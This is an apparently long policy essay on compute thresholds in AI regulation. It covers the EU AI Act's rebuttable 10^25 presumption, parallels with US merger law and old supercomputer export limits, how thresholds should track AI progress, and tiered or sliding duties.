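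### The procedure in Brussels

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities.

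The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that companies can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the total computing power before the main training run starts. A developer whose estimate is below the limit must still keep count of the computing power it uses.

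Under the guidelines, a developer should report the total to two significant figures. It would report 1.01 × 10^25 operations as 1.0 × 10^25, which is the threshold itself, and this suggests that the Commission is not very concerned about differences of 1%.

Along with the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. The safety duties apply until the developer learns that the Commission has accepted its argument. After that, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

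The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya, these include test results, autonomy, the tools a model can use and its number of registered users. The annex also contains a bright line, under which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission still has to decide whether to classify a model that reaches that number.

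| | Model above 10^25 operations | Model the Commission designates under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The developer, by notifying | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel |
| When the duties start | When the model passes the limit | When the developer learns of the designation |
| How to contest it | Arguments sent with the notification | A request for reassessment, after at least six months and with new reasons |

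The six-month rule applies only to designated models. When a developer contests the presumption, the European Commission may consider evidence received after the notification and may set conditions for reexamining the case, according to its FAQ.

### What the developer has to show

A developer can rebut the presumption mainly by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. Under the guidelines, developers should submit test results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them based on scaling laws, for example. The guidelines also strongly advise developers to describe the model's size, design, training data, training methods and expected use of tools. The standard is demanding because the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

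The Commission compares the model with the best models at the time of notification, so the level a developer has to stay below rises as the frontier advances. It will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. A developer at 1.1 × 10^25 should therefore need less evidence than one at 10^26, and the burden of proof grows with the distance above the limit, although the full duty to notify applies at the limit itself.

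A developer may instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed, and they exclude the most obvious one, that the developer has installed good safeguards. This exclusion seems right, because otherwise a developer could install safeguards once, gain an exemption, and no longer have a duty to maintain them.

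Most of the evidence will come from the developer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that AI companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. A developer rebutting the presumption would want its model to look weak, so it would prefer to submit low scores. Scores can depend heavily on the harness, the software used to run the model, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. The Commission can run its own evaluations, so it should rerun the tests with the harness that makes the model perform best.

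### Has any developer tried?

The European Commission has not said in its main public statements on enforcement that a threshold can create a presumption that a developer may rebut. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 experts and new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but does not mention rebuttal. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* does not mention it either, and refers only to information received and "technical compliance dialogues" with developers.

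Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Neither statement mentions the list, and the Commission does not seem to have published it by early December 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials must therefore have at least a working version of the list.

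The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe a confidential platform for filing rebuttals, so a developer could have won or lost one in private. Developers have probably made few attempts so far. They have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025, and the Commission treats later versions that the same company builds on the same pretraining run as the same model. A rebuttal is also commercially awkward, because the company has to prove that its product is not among the best.

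The EU's earlier Digital Markets Act uses nearly the same wording. Under that law, the Commission presumes that online services with enough users are important gateways between businesses and consumers. In 2023 it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not such gateways, although all three exceeded the numerical thresholds. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption and lost in court in 2024. So the Commission sometimes accepts rebuttals, at least where it can observe how people use a finished product.

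### Thirty per cent of Philadelphia's banking

American merger law has relied on a rebuttable presumption for over sixty years. The Clayton Act bans mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", a vague standard that requires courts to predict a merger's effects. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second and third largest banks in the Philadelphia area planned a merger that would have given them at least 30% of commercial banking there. The Supreme Court held that a merger is unlawful if it produces a firm with an "undue" market share and significantly increases concentration, unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that it is unlikely to harm competition. The Court declined to name the smallest share that would be too large, but was sure that 30% was enough.

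Companies have rebutted the presumption by showing that their market share is misleading. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the government relied on two producers' past coal sales. The Supreme Court allowed the merger because one of them had committed most of its reserves under long-term contracts and had little left to compete with. A developer that had wasted much of its compute on a failed training method could make a similar argument.

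In *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), a federal appeals court set out the steps that courts now generally follow in merger cases. The government uses market shares to establish a presumption against the merger, the companies answer with evidence, and the government then has to produce more. The burden of persuading the judge stays with the government throughout. The court thought the 1963 test was too strict in requiring companies to rebut the presumption "clearly", but added that they need more evidence when the government's figures are stronger. The EU's guidelines also consider how far a developer exceeds the threshold, but their use of "manifestly" is closer to the 1963 test.

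The figures have changed repeatedly. Since 1982 the American competition authorities have measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A merger between firms with market shares a and b raises H, the sum of the squared market shares, by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Under the 1992 guidelines, the authorities presumed harm if a merger raised H by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. They raised these figures to 200 and 2,500 in 2010. In 2023 they restored the 1992 figures and added a separate presumption for merged firms with shares above 30%.

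In a market with shares of 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10%, a merger of the two smallest firms raises H by 200 to 2,150. The authorities would have presumed harm under the 1992 and 2023 guidelines but not under those of 2010. Treating the same merger differently would be a serious injustice if the figure settled the case, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. In 2010 the government could still have challenged the merger with other evidence, and in 2023 the firms could have defended it. The 2023 guidelines also set a boundary at a 30% share, which the Court had treated as clearly too much in 1963.

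### What a presumption changes

The neighbouring-cases objection gets weaker under a presumption because the difference in treatment gets smaller. Suppose the duties above a limit cost €2 million, and a developer can contest them for €200,000 with a 70% chance of success. Its expected cost of crossing the limit is

€0.2 million + 30% × €2 million = €0.8 million,

ignoring the duties it owes during the review. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth €20 million to this developer, as in the earlier bunching example, the range of training runs that do not pay shrinks from 26% above the limit to about 10%. The objection does not disappear. The developer at 1.01 × 10^25 still has to file while the one at 0.99 does not, and officials may eventually have to separate two models that are almost equally close to the frontier.

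A presumption also helps answer the objection that thresholds measure the wrong thing, because evidence about capabilities can override the count of operations. But rebuttal only releases harmless models above the limit, and dangerous models below it are not covered unless the Commission designates them. Designation has had less attention. The Commission put off writing detailed rules on the criteria for it, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

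The choice of number matters less when mistakes can be corrected, but the number still has to be roughly right. The presumption in *Philadelphia National Bank* rested on the view that mergers of that size are inherently likely to harm competition. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, while Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced. By those figures, the presumption would have been right for 30% to 61% of the models it covered. The share has probably fallen since. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the limit within months. If most developers above a limit could rebut the presumption, lawmakers would do better to raise the limit.

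Contested cases also use up regulators' time. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff members of the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If 25 developers filed rebuttals in a year and each rebuttal occupied four officials for six weeks, the work would take about 13 of those 40 people full-time.

Developers lose some certainty too. They know whether they have to notify, but not whether their arguments will succeed. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. But without the option to contest the duties, a company close to the limit would certainly owe them, so having that option is unlikely to leave it worse off.

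The option to rebut mainly benefits well-funded companies with older or second-tier models. In the example above, a developer that had to spend €1.5 million on outside lawyers and testers would not contest the duties, because its expected saving is only €1.4 million. A large company with its own lawyers would contest them, so a small developer may pay for the duties even when its case is equally good. The largest companies have the weakest arguments for their best models, however, because those models define the frontier.

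### Rebutting a ban before training

Merger law shows that a presumption can work for a prohibition, even before anyone has acted, because companies usually have to defend a merger in advance. But judges in merger cases can examine firms, customers and contracts that already exist, whereas a model that a developer wants permission to train does not exist yet. A recital in the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after it is on the market.

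The EU can accept forecasts as evidence because a mistake does relatively little harm. If a model turns out to be stronger than predicted, the Commission can withdraw its exemption. A treaty that bans training above 10^24 operations to prevent a catastrophe would need much better evidence.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a proposed model is catastrophically dangerous. A forecasting method gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and, by mistake, for 5% of dangerous ones. After a reassuring result, the chance of danger is

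(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.11%.

If a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as the model would do good, inspectors should allow training only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.1%, so this developer narrowly fails. These numbers are invented, and the real error rates would be very hard to establish because nobody has a set of catastrophically dangerous models on which to test a forecast.

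Inspectors could make permission provisional and test the model at intervals during training. That would catch some bad forecasts, but only if the tests detected the danger before the model could cause harm or someone could steal it.

A ban could more safely allow rebuttals based on what a model is for. The EU's guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 operations that do not count as general-purpose, including ones that can only play chess or model the weather. Inspectors could check much of this before training by looking at the data and the design, as the judges in *General Dynamics* looked at coal reserves and contracts. The exemptions in MIRI's draft treaty are of this kind. A company that wanted to train a larger general-purpose model could not offer such evidence and would have to rely on a forecast.

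## Can a threshold move as AI advances?

Rebuttals correct mistakes about individual models, but the number that creates the presumption still goes out of date. Lawmakers can revise it, but they have to decide whether to raise or lower it, because one of the two main trends in AI is a reason to raise a compute threshold and the other is a reason to lower it.

### Up or down?

Suppose a legislature sets a limit of 10^25 operations and wants it to keep catching models with the same abilities. If training methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years the limit has to fall to

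L = 10^25 / g^t

Another legislature might want its limit to stay at the same distance from the largest models. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of c each year, that limit has to rise to

L = 10^25 × c^t

With round figures of 3 for g and 4 for c, the two limits start at the same number but reach 1.1 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^26 after two years, a 144-fold difference.

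Published estimates of the two rates vary. One has efficiency doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, while MIRI cites threefold. Erben and colleagues put compute growth at four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, which works out to 4.5-fold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute growth per year | Limit in two years, same capability | Limit in two years, same distance from the largest runs | Ratio |
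|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 100 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 151 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 225 |

The largest known training runs have recently grown more slowly than past growth rates for compute would predict. When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at about 5 × 10^25. Three years later it is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, which is ten times larger. Growth of 4.1-fold a year would have made it 69 times larger. Developers publish little about their newest models, so the true increase may be larger.

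On the known figures, if the European limit of 10^25 had risen in proportion to the largest training run, it would now be 10^26. If it had been adjusted to keep covering models of the same capability, with threefold gains in efficiency, it would be about 4 × 10^23. Someone who calls 10^25 out of date could therefore mean that it is ten times too low or 27 times too high.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should fall as methods improve if it is meant to mark a dangerous level of ability, but rise if it is meant to pick out the leading developers. Erben and colleagues add two more reasons for raising it. Regulators can examine only so many models, and a given ability may become less dangerous as people build defences against it.

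Lowering a limit to 10^24 would cover efficient new models, but it would also cover older models that used as much compute with worse methods and can do much less. A legislature could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each year of training, though this would make the law more complicated.

A limit set relative to the leading developers avoids that problem. If every developer's methods improve equally, the same companies stay in the lead, and the limit does not have to fall. It would miss only a developer whose methods were much better than everyone else's.

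### Tying the number to a statistic

A legislature can write a formula into law that ties a threshold to a published figure, as American merger law does. Companies must report planned mergers above a certain value, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000 and tied to gross national product. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. No official has to decide on each adjustment, so there is nobody to lobby, and companies can roughly predict next year's threshold.

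An AI limit that grew 4.1-fold a year would move as far in eight months as the merger limit did in 25 years, so tying it to a poorly chosen statistic would do damage quickly. If the EU had tied its limit to the growth trend in December 2023, the limit would now be 6.9 × 10^26. Every model with a public estimate, including Grok 4, would be below it. The rule would have stopped applying to these models without a vote to repeal it.

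Erben and colleagues suggest setting the limit one order of magnitude below the largest known training run or, for more robustness, following the overall trend. With Grok 4 as the reference, the limit would be 5 × 10^25. Using the largest known run ties the limit to what developers have done, but it also lets a single company move the limit for everyone. If one developer announced a run of 5 × 10^27, the limit would rise to 5 × 10^26, and nearly all of its competitors would immediately be exempt from the duties. An average of the ten largest recent runs would be harder to shift.

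Someone also has to produce the statistic, and most of Epoch AI's estimates are too rough to determine who has legal duties. A regulator could get better figures from developers' confidential records, but then companies could no longer check the calculation, and a small developer could not work out next year's limit for itself.

### Leaving the number to an agency

The EU and California both provide for officials to review their thresholds, but give them different powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which amends parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months. This is a real check on the Commission. Critics said the office that would have revised the threshold in California's failed bill, SB 1047, lacked such a check.

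Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art". The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments to consider. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, so the examples don't settle which way it should move.

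The article has no timetable either, and no formula, as Ansari points out. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Act requires the Commission to review its list of high-risk uses of AI every year, but the FAQ mentions no such schedule for the compute threshold. A duty to act "when necessary" is hard to enforce if the people who have that duty also decide when action is necessary.

California's SB 53 sets a timetable for reviewing its threshold, but only the legislature can change it. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that a new definition would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify that. Requiring legislation protects developers from sudden changes by officials, but a recommendation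 could wait a year or more for a bill while efficiency triples.

### Measuring the distance from the best models

The most direct way to follow the frontier is to define the covered models by comparison with the most advanced ones instead of by a fixed number. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities this way and uses 10^25 as a proxy for that comparison. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says updates should ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". It also accepts that the set of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art evolves and society adapts.

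A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps a regulator's workload steadier than a fixed one. The Centre for the Governance of AI forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run at the time, its median forecast was only 14 to 16 new ones a year from 2025 to 2028.

A threshold set relative to the frontier makes it harder for developers to know whether they will be covered. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use, but its distance from the frontier depends on what competitors are building in secret. It could start training outside the covered group and finish inside it because a rival's larger run had failed. The AI Act therefore sensibly combines a definition that states the aim with a fixed number that developers can use to determine when to notify regulators. But this works only if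 somebody keeps updating the number to match the definition.

### Three years without a revision

France asked for a change before the EU's duties had begun. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported in January that the French government wanted the threshold, criteria and indicators updated by 2 August 2025. By July, Germany had joined France. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, the two governments wanted a higher limit to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the subject separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

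The study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre gave the campaign technical support. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the limit to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also proposed that the enforcement authority review the limit twice a year with technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the limit covers, how much recent models have improved, and what is known about efficiency gains.

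They argue more convincingly for regular reviews than for a limit of 10^26. Only two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list have estimates above 10^26, so that limit would have missed most of the 10 to 20 models they meant to cover. They expected compute to keep growing fast, and their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Because the forecasts are so uncertain, it makes sense to count the models before moving the limit.

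The revision then stalled. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026. In April Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In May the Parliament and the Council amended the Act to deal with missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes, but they left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. Enforcement began in August with that threshold, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted a delegated act by early December 2026.

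The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and there are surely more models now. With 10 to 20 models, each would have two to four people. This is a good reason to examine fewer models closely, but it isn't evidence that the others are safe. The EU could also hire more evaluators, or keep the lower limit and have its staff start with the most capable models.

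### The limit on exporting computers

The United States spent years raising a limit on computing. In the 1990s it required licences to export fast computers, which could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. In 1994 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to 1,500. The Clinton administration then sorted countries into four groups and set separate limits for each. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third group, where military buyers at first faced a lower limit than civilian ones.

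| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third group (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, staying unchanged for almost four years and then rising in five steps over 30 months. Meanwhile, ordinary products had become powerful enough to fall under the controls. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so powerful that the US government classed it as a weapon.

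Congress had deliberately made some changes slower. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. To raise that figure, the president had to justify the change to Congress and then wait 180 days. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly criticised the revisions. In 1998 it found that the administration had based the limit of 7,000 on a Stanford study. The study argued that such machines were becoming too common to control, but did not assess what countries of concern could do with them. In 2000 the auditors called the system ineffective because a buyer could link many slower computers that needed no licence. In 2002 they found that the justification for 190,000 again did not adequately address military uses. The Commerce Department replaced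 MTOPS with a different measure of performance in 2006.

The administration had a reasonable argument for following the market, since an export ban achieves little if buyers can get the same machine elsewhere. But the limit came to reflect how hard computers were to obtain instead of how dangerous they were. A weapons calculation that needed a 10,000-MTOPS computer in 1996 could still run on one in 2002, when exporters could ship that machine to a civilian buyer in China without a licence.

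Linked computers also show that revision can fix an out-of-date number but not a wrong measure. However often officials changed the number, they were still measuring one machine at a time. Similarly, moving 10^25 up or down would not help much if developers got most of their gains from computation after training.

### Who pushes, and how much notice they get

All five changes to the export limit in the table were increases, and the governments that campaigned in Brussels also wanted an increase. Companies covered by a limit know it and can calculate what they would save if it rose, while most of the people a lower limit might protect don't know it exists. A power to revise a limit will therefore attract pressure mainly to raise it, even when half of the arithmetic supports lowering it.

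Not every increase is a favour to industry. Erben and colleagues reached the same conclusion as France and Germany for reasons that fit the Act's stated aim. A requirement to publish the evidence would help outsiders tell which increases are favours. An AI regulator that raised a limit could be required to state how many models the change would exempt, what the most capable of them could do, and why those abilities were no longer worrying. The American law of 1997 required something similar. Auditors could show that the reports fell short because they had a list of questions to check them against, but they could not stop the increases.

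Frequent reviews keep the limit accurate but make it harder to plan around. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a limit meant to track it will be off by a factor of two just before each review if reviews happen twice a year, four if they happen yearly, and 69 if they happen every three years. Erben and colleagues say that training a leading model usually takes two to four months, so even with twice-yearly reviews, most developers would have one limit for a whole run.

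Raising the threshold releases developers from duties, so it can take effect at once. Lowering it could impose duties on a company that has already spent its money, so a cut should apply only to training that starts after a notice period. Six months' notice would make the threshold only fairly slightly less accurate. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained at the old limit at the end of those six months would be about as capable as one trained with 1.7 times as much compute when the cut was announced.

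Developers may also time their training to suit the rules. A company planning to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations might wait a few months if it expected the limit to double. This is harmless if the limit exists only to identify the leading developers, because a company that can wait is probably not one of them.

### When the line rises with the danger

A frontier-relative limit suits duties to test and report on the newest models, since people have the least experience with them. It does not measure whether a model is dangerous. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so a model that leads the field today will have about a tenth of the leaders' horizon in a year, but it will be just as good at breaking into a network. By then, more people may have access to similar models, which would make an attack more likely. If the model's hacking skill once justified safeguards, the good reason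 to remove them would be that defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit. Comparing the model with newer ones does not show whether they have.

A ban can defeat its own purpose if its threshold rises with the frontier. Suppose a treaty allowed any training run up to twice the size of the largest so far. Ten legal runs could then raise the largest from 5 × 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^29. Each new model would be only somewhat larger than one people had already lived with, and the treaty would permit it on the same reasoning that leads the self-torturer to turn the dial each week.

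Negotiators could instead set the limit at a tenth of the largest run. If everyone obeyed, the largest run would never change and the limit would stay at 5 × 10^25 operations, so it would in effect be a fixed number. If someone secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the limit would rise tenfold for everybody else once the breach was discovered. The treaty could prevent this by referring to the largest run on the day of signature, but that would make the limit explicitly fixed.

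If a ban is meant to stay below an unknown danger point, its cap has to fall as training methods improve, unless new evidence shows that the danger is further away than people feared. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100 chips need two years to reach the original cap. They would reach the new one in three days, so inspectors would have to look for clusters far smaller than any they could hope to find. A falling cap can therefore work for only a few years, after which a ban would depend on slowing the improvement in training methods, as MIRI's draft treaty tries to do.

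## Do stepwise obligations or graded zones answer the objection?

Lawmakers could shrink the jump in duties at a threshold by letting duties build up gradually as models get larger or more capable. Moving the threshold would change which models fall just above it but leave the jump as large as before. Gradual duties respond most directly to the neighbouring-cases objection, because two models that hardly differ would carry nearly the same duties.

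### Dimmers and light switches

Adam Kolber, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, made the general case for gradual laws in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014) and restated it in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). Kolber calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the facts brings a gradual change in the legal consequences, and bumpy if the change has no legal effect until it reaches a threshold, where the full consequences apply at once.

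For example, Arkansas can add ten years to the sentence of anyone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. A dealer 900 feet away faces the same increase as one 100 feet away, while a dealer at 1,001 feet faces none. Kolber thinks punishment should rise steadily with blame or dangerousness, so in his view a law like this punishes some people too much and others too little. A law can be made smoother without making its wording vaguer. A flat $100 fine for speeding and a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit both depend on an exact limit, but the second rises gradually with the driver's speed.

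In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021), Kolber adds that jurors, judges and scholars often draw lines without enough information about where to put them. A slightly misplaced line gives slightly wrong results under a smooth law but may give very wrong results under a bumpy one. The same reasoning supports smooth AI laws, since nobody can say whether 10^25 or 2 × 10^25 operations is the better limit.

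Accident law has already moved from a sharp threshold toward a graded rule. Many American states used to deny all compensation to an injured person who was even slightly at fault, so a victim with $100,000 of losses and 1% of the blame got nothing. Most now reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the blame, so that victim would get $99,000. But some states still deny compensation to a victim who bears half the blame or more, so at that point it drops from about $50,000 to zero.

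### Can anyone rank the cases in between?

In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, Leo Katz and Alvaro Sandroni (2021) doubt that courts can give intermediate cases intermediate treatment. To give a case 60% of the usual treatment, a judge has to be able to say that it is 60% of the way along, and they argue that usually nobody can. They borrow an example from Endicott, who compares 1,000 people scattered across Hyde Park with six people shouting outside a government building. Both groups might be borderline crowds, but neither is more of a crowd than the other, because the first is larger and the second is denser.

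Training compute is a single number, but measuring a model's danger can require combining scores from several tests. Suppose one model scores 80 on a hacking test and 40 on a biology test, while another scores 50 and 75. If the two tests count equally, the second model has the higher combined score, 62.5 to 60. If hacking counts for 60% of the total, the first model does, 64 to 60. A duty that rose smoothly with the combined score would depend on weights that critics could call arbitrary.

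Regulators can avoid some of this by giving each ability its own scale, so that the hacking score determines the protections against hacking. The objection also cannot hold for every mixed quantity, since juries now assign percentages of fault even though carelessness has many aspects. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, accepts that smooth laws are preferable but warns that the choice of what to measure is open to dispute. Kolber agrees that this choice comes first. Even if a duty rises smoothly with compute, compute may still be the wrong measure.

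Another reply is that morality has a real break between permissible and wrong acts. Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, thinks this common view is mistaken but notes that Kolber's argument depends on rejecting it. The reply matters less for most AI thresholds, because a developer that passes 10^25 operations has done nothing wrong and only acquires duties. Segev also raises the practical point that simplicity and clarity prevent injustice too. Without much more evidence, Segev thinks the law is as likely to be too smooth already as too bumpy.

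Kolber concedes four drawbacks of smoothing: courts have to determine exactly where a case falls, some consequences do not divide neatly, people may get less warning of what they face, and officials may gain discretion that they use unfairly. A formula based on compute largely avoids the problems of measurement, warning and discretion, since developers already count their operations and could work out their duties in advance. Consequences that do not divide neatly are a bigger problem. An auditor can do half as much work, but a company with half the necessary security controls may be as easy to rob as one with none.

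### Tiers, bands and sliding scales

The simplest gradual design is a set of tiers, each with more duties than the last. The EU has two tiers for general-purpose models, with lighter duties from about 10^23 operations and safety duties from 10^25. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed were unsure how many tiers there should be.

A *monitored band* sits just below a prohibition. Koopmanschap and Barten list the figures in four proposed international agreements. In three of them, licensing or monitoring begins at a hundredth of the level of the ban. Two also limit how fast a computing cluster may run and use the same ratio there. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the industry takes a little over three years to cross a band that wide. Models improve in discrete releases, so a single release could skip a narrow band. But a wider band starts lower, which gives inspectors more developers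 to watch.

A *sliding duty* has no steps above its starting point. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend at least

B = €1 million × log₁₀(C / 10^24)

on outside audits, where C is the model's training compute and the duty starts at 10^24 operations. The minimum is €1 million at 10^25 and €2 million at 10^26. For the models at 0.99 and 1.01 × 10^25, the two minimums differ by about €8,700.

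Compulsory insurance could work similarly. If the law required €10 million of cover for every 10^24 operations, the same two models would need €99 million and €101 million. Insurers might also charge more for models they thought dangerous, so premiums would reflect information that a count of operations leaves out. However, insurers have no record of AI disasters on which to base their prices.

An online post, *brackets are a bad way to regulate*, argues that formulas like these are better than any number of tiers, because people in a tier have a reason to do only the minimum needed to qualify for it. Its example is American drug law, under which the minimum sentence for cocaine rises at 500 grams and again at 5 kilograms, so a dealer with 4,900 grams faces the same minimum as one with 500. Formulas work well for money and working hours but badly for a duty to notify the government, because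 a developer either gives notice or doesn't.

### What happens to the total at stake

Let J be the cost of the duties that begin at a single threshold. If lawmakers replace that threshold with k equal steps, each step costs J/k. A developer at a border now has less to argue about, but there are k borders. If each has n models close enough to it for a dispute, the total at stake is

k × n × J/k = nJ

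which is the same as before.

The number of disputes can still change a lot. Suppose there are duties worth €2 million and three borderline models a year at each step. Suppose also, as in the earlier rebuttal example, that contesting a decision costs a developer €200,000 and succeeds 70% of the time.

| Number of steps | Cost of each step | Borderline models a year | Total at stake | Expected gain from contesting | Developers' spending on disputes |
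|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2 million | 3 | €6 million | €1.4 million | €0.6 million |
| 4 | €500,000 | 12 | €6 million | €350,000 | €2.4 million |
| 8 | €250,000 | 24 | €6 million | €175,000 | none |

No developer gains enough from a dispute to justify its cost when there are eight steps, but every borderline developer still does when there are four, and there are four times as many borderline developers as with a single step. A legislature that adds only a few steps may therefore get more litigation than it had with one. In practice, the cost of a dispute varies and companies spend less on small ones, so the change between four and eight steps would be less abrupt.

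Accident law offers some evidence that judges expected smaller stakes to mean less work. De Mot, Faure and Klick (2015), in *Appellate Caseload and the Switch to Comparative Negligence*, found that states where appeal courts' caseloads were growing faster were quicker to adopt proportional compensation, and that some judges had predicted fewer appeals. These findings don't show that appeals fell. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016) points out that proportional compensation also makes courts decide more questions of fault, and counts this as a benefit because the decisions teach people how to avoid accidents. Similarly, auditing models at every level would give regulators information about models that a single threshold would leave out.

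The same arithmetic applies to mistakes as to disputes. If regulators put a third of the borderline models on the wrong side, a single threshold produces one €2 million mistake a year, while eight steps produce eight mistakes of €250,000. The total is the same, but the small mistakes do less harm. A model placed one step too low gets a slightly less thorough audit, whereas under a single threshold it might get none.

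Smaller steps also reduce how much developers give up by bunching below a limit. In the earlier example, a €2 million jump made it unprofitable to exceed the limit by less than 26%. Eight steps of €250,000 would each create a gap of about 3%, and together the gaps would cover the same range, since 1.029^8 is about 1.26. The same number of developers would trim their models, but each would give up an eighth as much on average.

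People do not always adjust their behavior to stay just below a step. In Finland, speeding fines start to depend on income once a driver is more than 20 km/h over the limit, and the typical fine jumps at that point. *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* (Kaila, 2026) found no cluster of drivers just below that point, although drivers who received the larger fines reoffended less for a short time. AI developers plan their training runs and employ lawyers, so they are more likely than drivers to stay just below a step.

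These calculations assume that models are spread evenly along the scale, which they are not. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 31 models between 10^25 and 10^26 and only two above 10^26. Adding steps below an existing limit would therefore bring in more developers than adding the same number above it would relieve. Regulators would also have to justify and update eight numbers instead of one, although an error in any of them would matter less.

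### The step that remains

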